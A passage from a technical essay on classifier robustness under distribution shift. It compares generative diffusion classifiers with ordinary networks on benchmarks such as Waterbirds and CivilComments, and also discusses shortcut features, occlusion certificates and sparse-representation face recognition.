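- FMoW contains satellite images and shifts across regions and years.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on which people the comment mentions.

The rival methods were ordinary training, two that emphasize examples that are hard for a first network to classify, and one that balances the classes. All classifiers were trained from scratch, without using knowledge of the shift for tuning. In the table, "Shifted" means accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon17 and on the worst group for the other datasets.

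| Benchmark | Ordinary: original | Ordinary: shifted | Best rival: shifted | Generative: original | Generative: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier has the highest accuracy on shifted data on every benchmark. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network does worse than random guessing between the two classes because it relies on the background even when it is misleading.

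The generative classifiers nevertheless show no effective robustness on Waterbirds or FMoW. They lie on the same line relating original accuracy to accuracy under shift as the ordinary networks, so they do better under shift by about as much as their higher original accuracy predicts. They lie above the line on CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps also on Camelyon17, where the results are noisy.

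In the two clear cases above the line, the generative classifier has lower original accuracy. On CivilComments it gains 8.1 points on the worst group but loses 10.8 overall, a poor trade-off unless errors on that group matter much more than others. I would not count CelebA as a practical win, because the classifier leads class balancing by half a point on a group with very few pictures, and class balancing has a higher original accuracy of 94.1 per cent.

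Part of the Waterbirds result may also come from other training data, because the diffusion model works on pictures compressed by a pretrained component. When Li and colleagues replaced this compressor with a simple linear one fitted to each benchmark, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4 to 61.7 per cent, which is still far above the rival classifiers. On Camelyon17, the same change raised accuracy on shifted data from 90.8 to 93.8 per cent.

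### When the shortcut loses

The cleanest evidence about the cause comes from CivilComments, where Li, Kumar and Pathak trained the same architecture in different ways. When trained to predict the class from the comment, it scored 35.7 per cent on the worst group. Training it to predict the words as well, without first giving it the class, left the score at 35.4 per cent. Training it to predict the words from the class raised the score to 61.4 per cent. Neither network size nor extra training in modelling text explains the difference.

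They also tracked how strongly each example affected the network's parameters during training. For the ordinary classifier, comments where the shortcut worked soon had no effect, so it stopped learning from them. For the generative classifier, their effect did not fade.

A calculation shows when modelling the features protects against a shortcut. Suppose the class $y$ is 1 or −1, the core feature equals $y$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, and the shortcut equals $y$ for 90 per cent of pictures and $-y$ for the rest. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, weights each feature by the gap between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. For the shortcut, the gap is 1.6 and the variance is 0.36, so its weight is 4.4 however noisy the core feature is.

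| Noise $s$ in the core feature | Weight on the core feature | Error when the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 89 | Almost 0% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 37% |

The classifier gives almost no weight to the shortcut when the core feature is reliable, but gives the two features similar weights when the core feature is noisy. In the noisy case, using the core feature alone would give an error of only 5 per cent on the misleading pictures.

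Li, Kumar and Pathak ran a version of this problem with 1,024 added features of pure noise. At $s$ = 0.15, discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, needed thousands. At $s$ = 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both the original and the shifted population. So a generative classifier favours the features that predict the class most consistently, which helps under shift only if those features still predict the class after the shift.

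For a two-class problem, the diffusion classifier needs 200 passes through the network per picture, because it tries 100 draws of noise under each class name. Li, Kumar and Pathak call this impractical at present. The certificates for diffusion classifiers do not explain the gains, because they cover only very small ℓ2 changes, and replacing a lake with a forest is a much larger one.

Dai and colleagues (2022) reported in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* that networks with convolutional sparse-coding layers can be more robust to corrupted inputs than ordinary networks. Their method readjusts the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction for the corrupted inputs. Adjusting an ordinary network at test time can also improve its accuracy on corrupted pictures, so the role of sparsity is hard to isolate. A fair comparison would keep the trade-off fixed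 or let the ordinary network adapt too. Sun, Mehra and colleagues found test-time adaptation ineffective when they combined it with certified defences.

### Moving along the line or above it

If shifted accuracy follows original accuracy, a better classifier of the usual kind should also do better under shift. In the experiments of Li, Kumar and Pathak, making the network larger mostly did not help. Going from 50 to 152 layers did not improve shifted accuracy on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the first step, to 101 layers, helped. Larger generative classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a small one was more accurate under shift than one 5.5 times its size.

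The line also holds for more than one architecture. Li, Kumar and Pathak compared their generative classifier with published results for ordinary networks on Living-17 and Entity-30, two benchmarks where the test pictures show different subtypes of each class from the training pictures, such as new breeds of dog. The ordinary networks differed in architecture, in the image edits used for training and in whether they were trained adversarially. The generative classifier was above their trend on both benchmarks, clearly on Entity-30 and less clearly on Living-17.

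More varied training data is the main alternative. Li, Kumar and Pathak describe it as the only earlier approach to make significant progress, and note that it works by including the test conditions in the training data. In their test, a network pretrained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs did better on CelebA than one trained from scratch, but it did not close the gap in effective robustness.

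If a network was trained on web photographs that include plenty of fog, the fog images in ImageNet-C don't test it on an unfamiliar condition. A high score on them would be useful to someone who expects fog, but it would be weak evidence of how the network handles conditions that web photographs lack, such as one hospital's way of staining tissue.

### Covered objects

The corruption benchmarks are little use for measuring robustness to occlusion, because none of their 15 corruption types places a solid object in front of the subject, though frost and snow come closest.

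PatchCleanser certifies a photograph only if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet with a vision transformer was 62.1 per cent in 2021, so the transformer's accuracy under any one pair, which can hide 16 per cent of the photograph, was at least that high. It was probably higher for most pairs, since an error under a single pair is enough to disqualify a photograph.

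Blank masks are an easier test than real objects, because a blank area gives no evidence for any class. A dog sitting in front of a bicycle hides the wheels and also adds evidence for the class "dog". PatchCleanser's guarantee does not cover a dog that hides 16 per cent of the picture, so the 62.1 per cent figure does not apply.

This result can't be meaningfully compared with that of SRC, which recognised 99.8 per cent of the Yale faces with a fifth of each picture covered. SRC had to choose among 38 people in aligned frontal photographs with a block at a random place, while the transformer had to choose among 1,000 classes of object in any position with the masks at the worst place. None of the networks measured on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 or the shift benchmarks above was tested on the AR scarves, so these experiments don't show whether a modern network would beat SRC there. A useful test would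 give both methods the same training photographs of the same people and score them on the same real coverings.

SRC has a guarantee against uniform dimming that smoothed networks lack, and this can be shown mathematically without testing both on the same data. Halving the brightness of every pixel halves the coefficients, the error and every person's residual in SRC's solution, so SRC still chooses the same person, provided the camera does not clip or round the dark pixels. For smoothed networks, uniform dimming is a large ℓ2 change, far outside their certificates, and brightness is among the changes that shrink their average radius most. SRC has no such guarantee when the face turns or the picture shifts by a few pixels.
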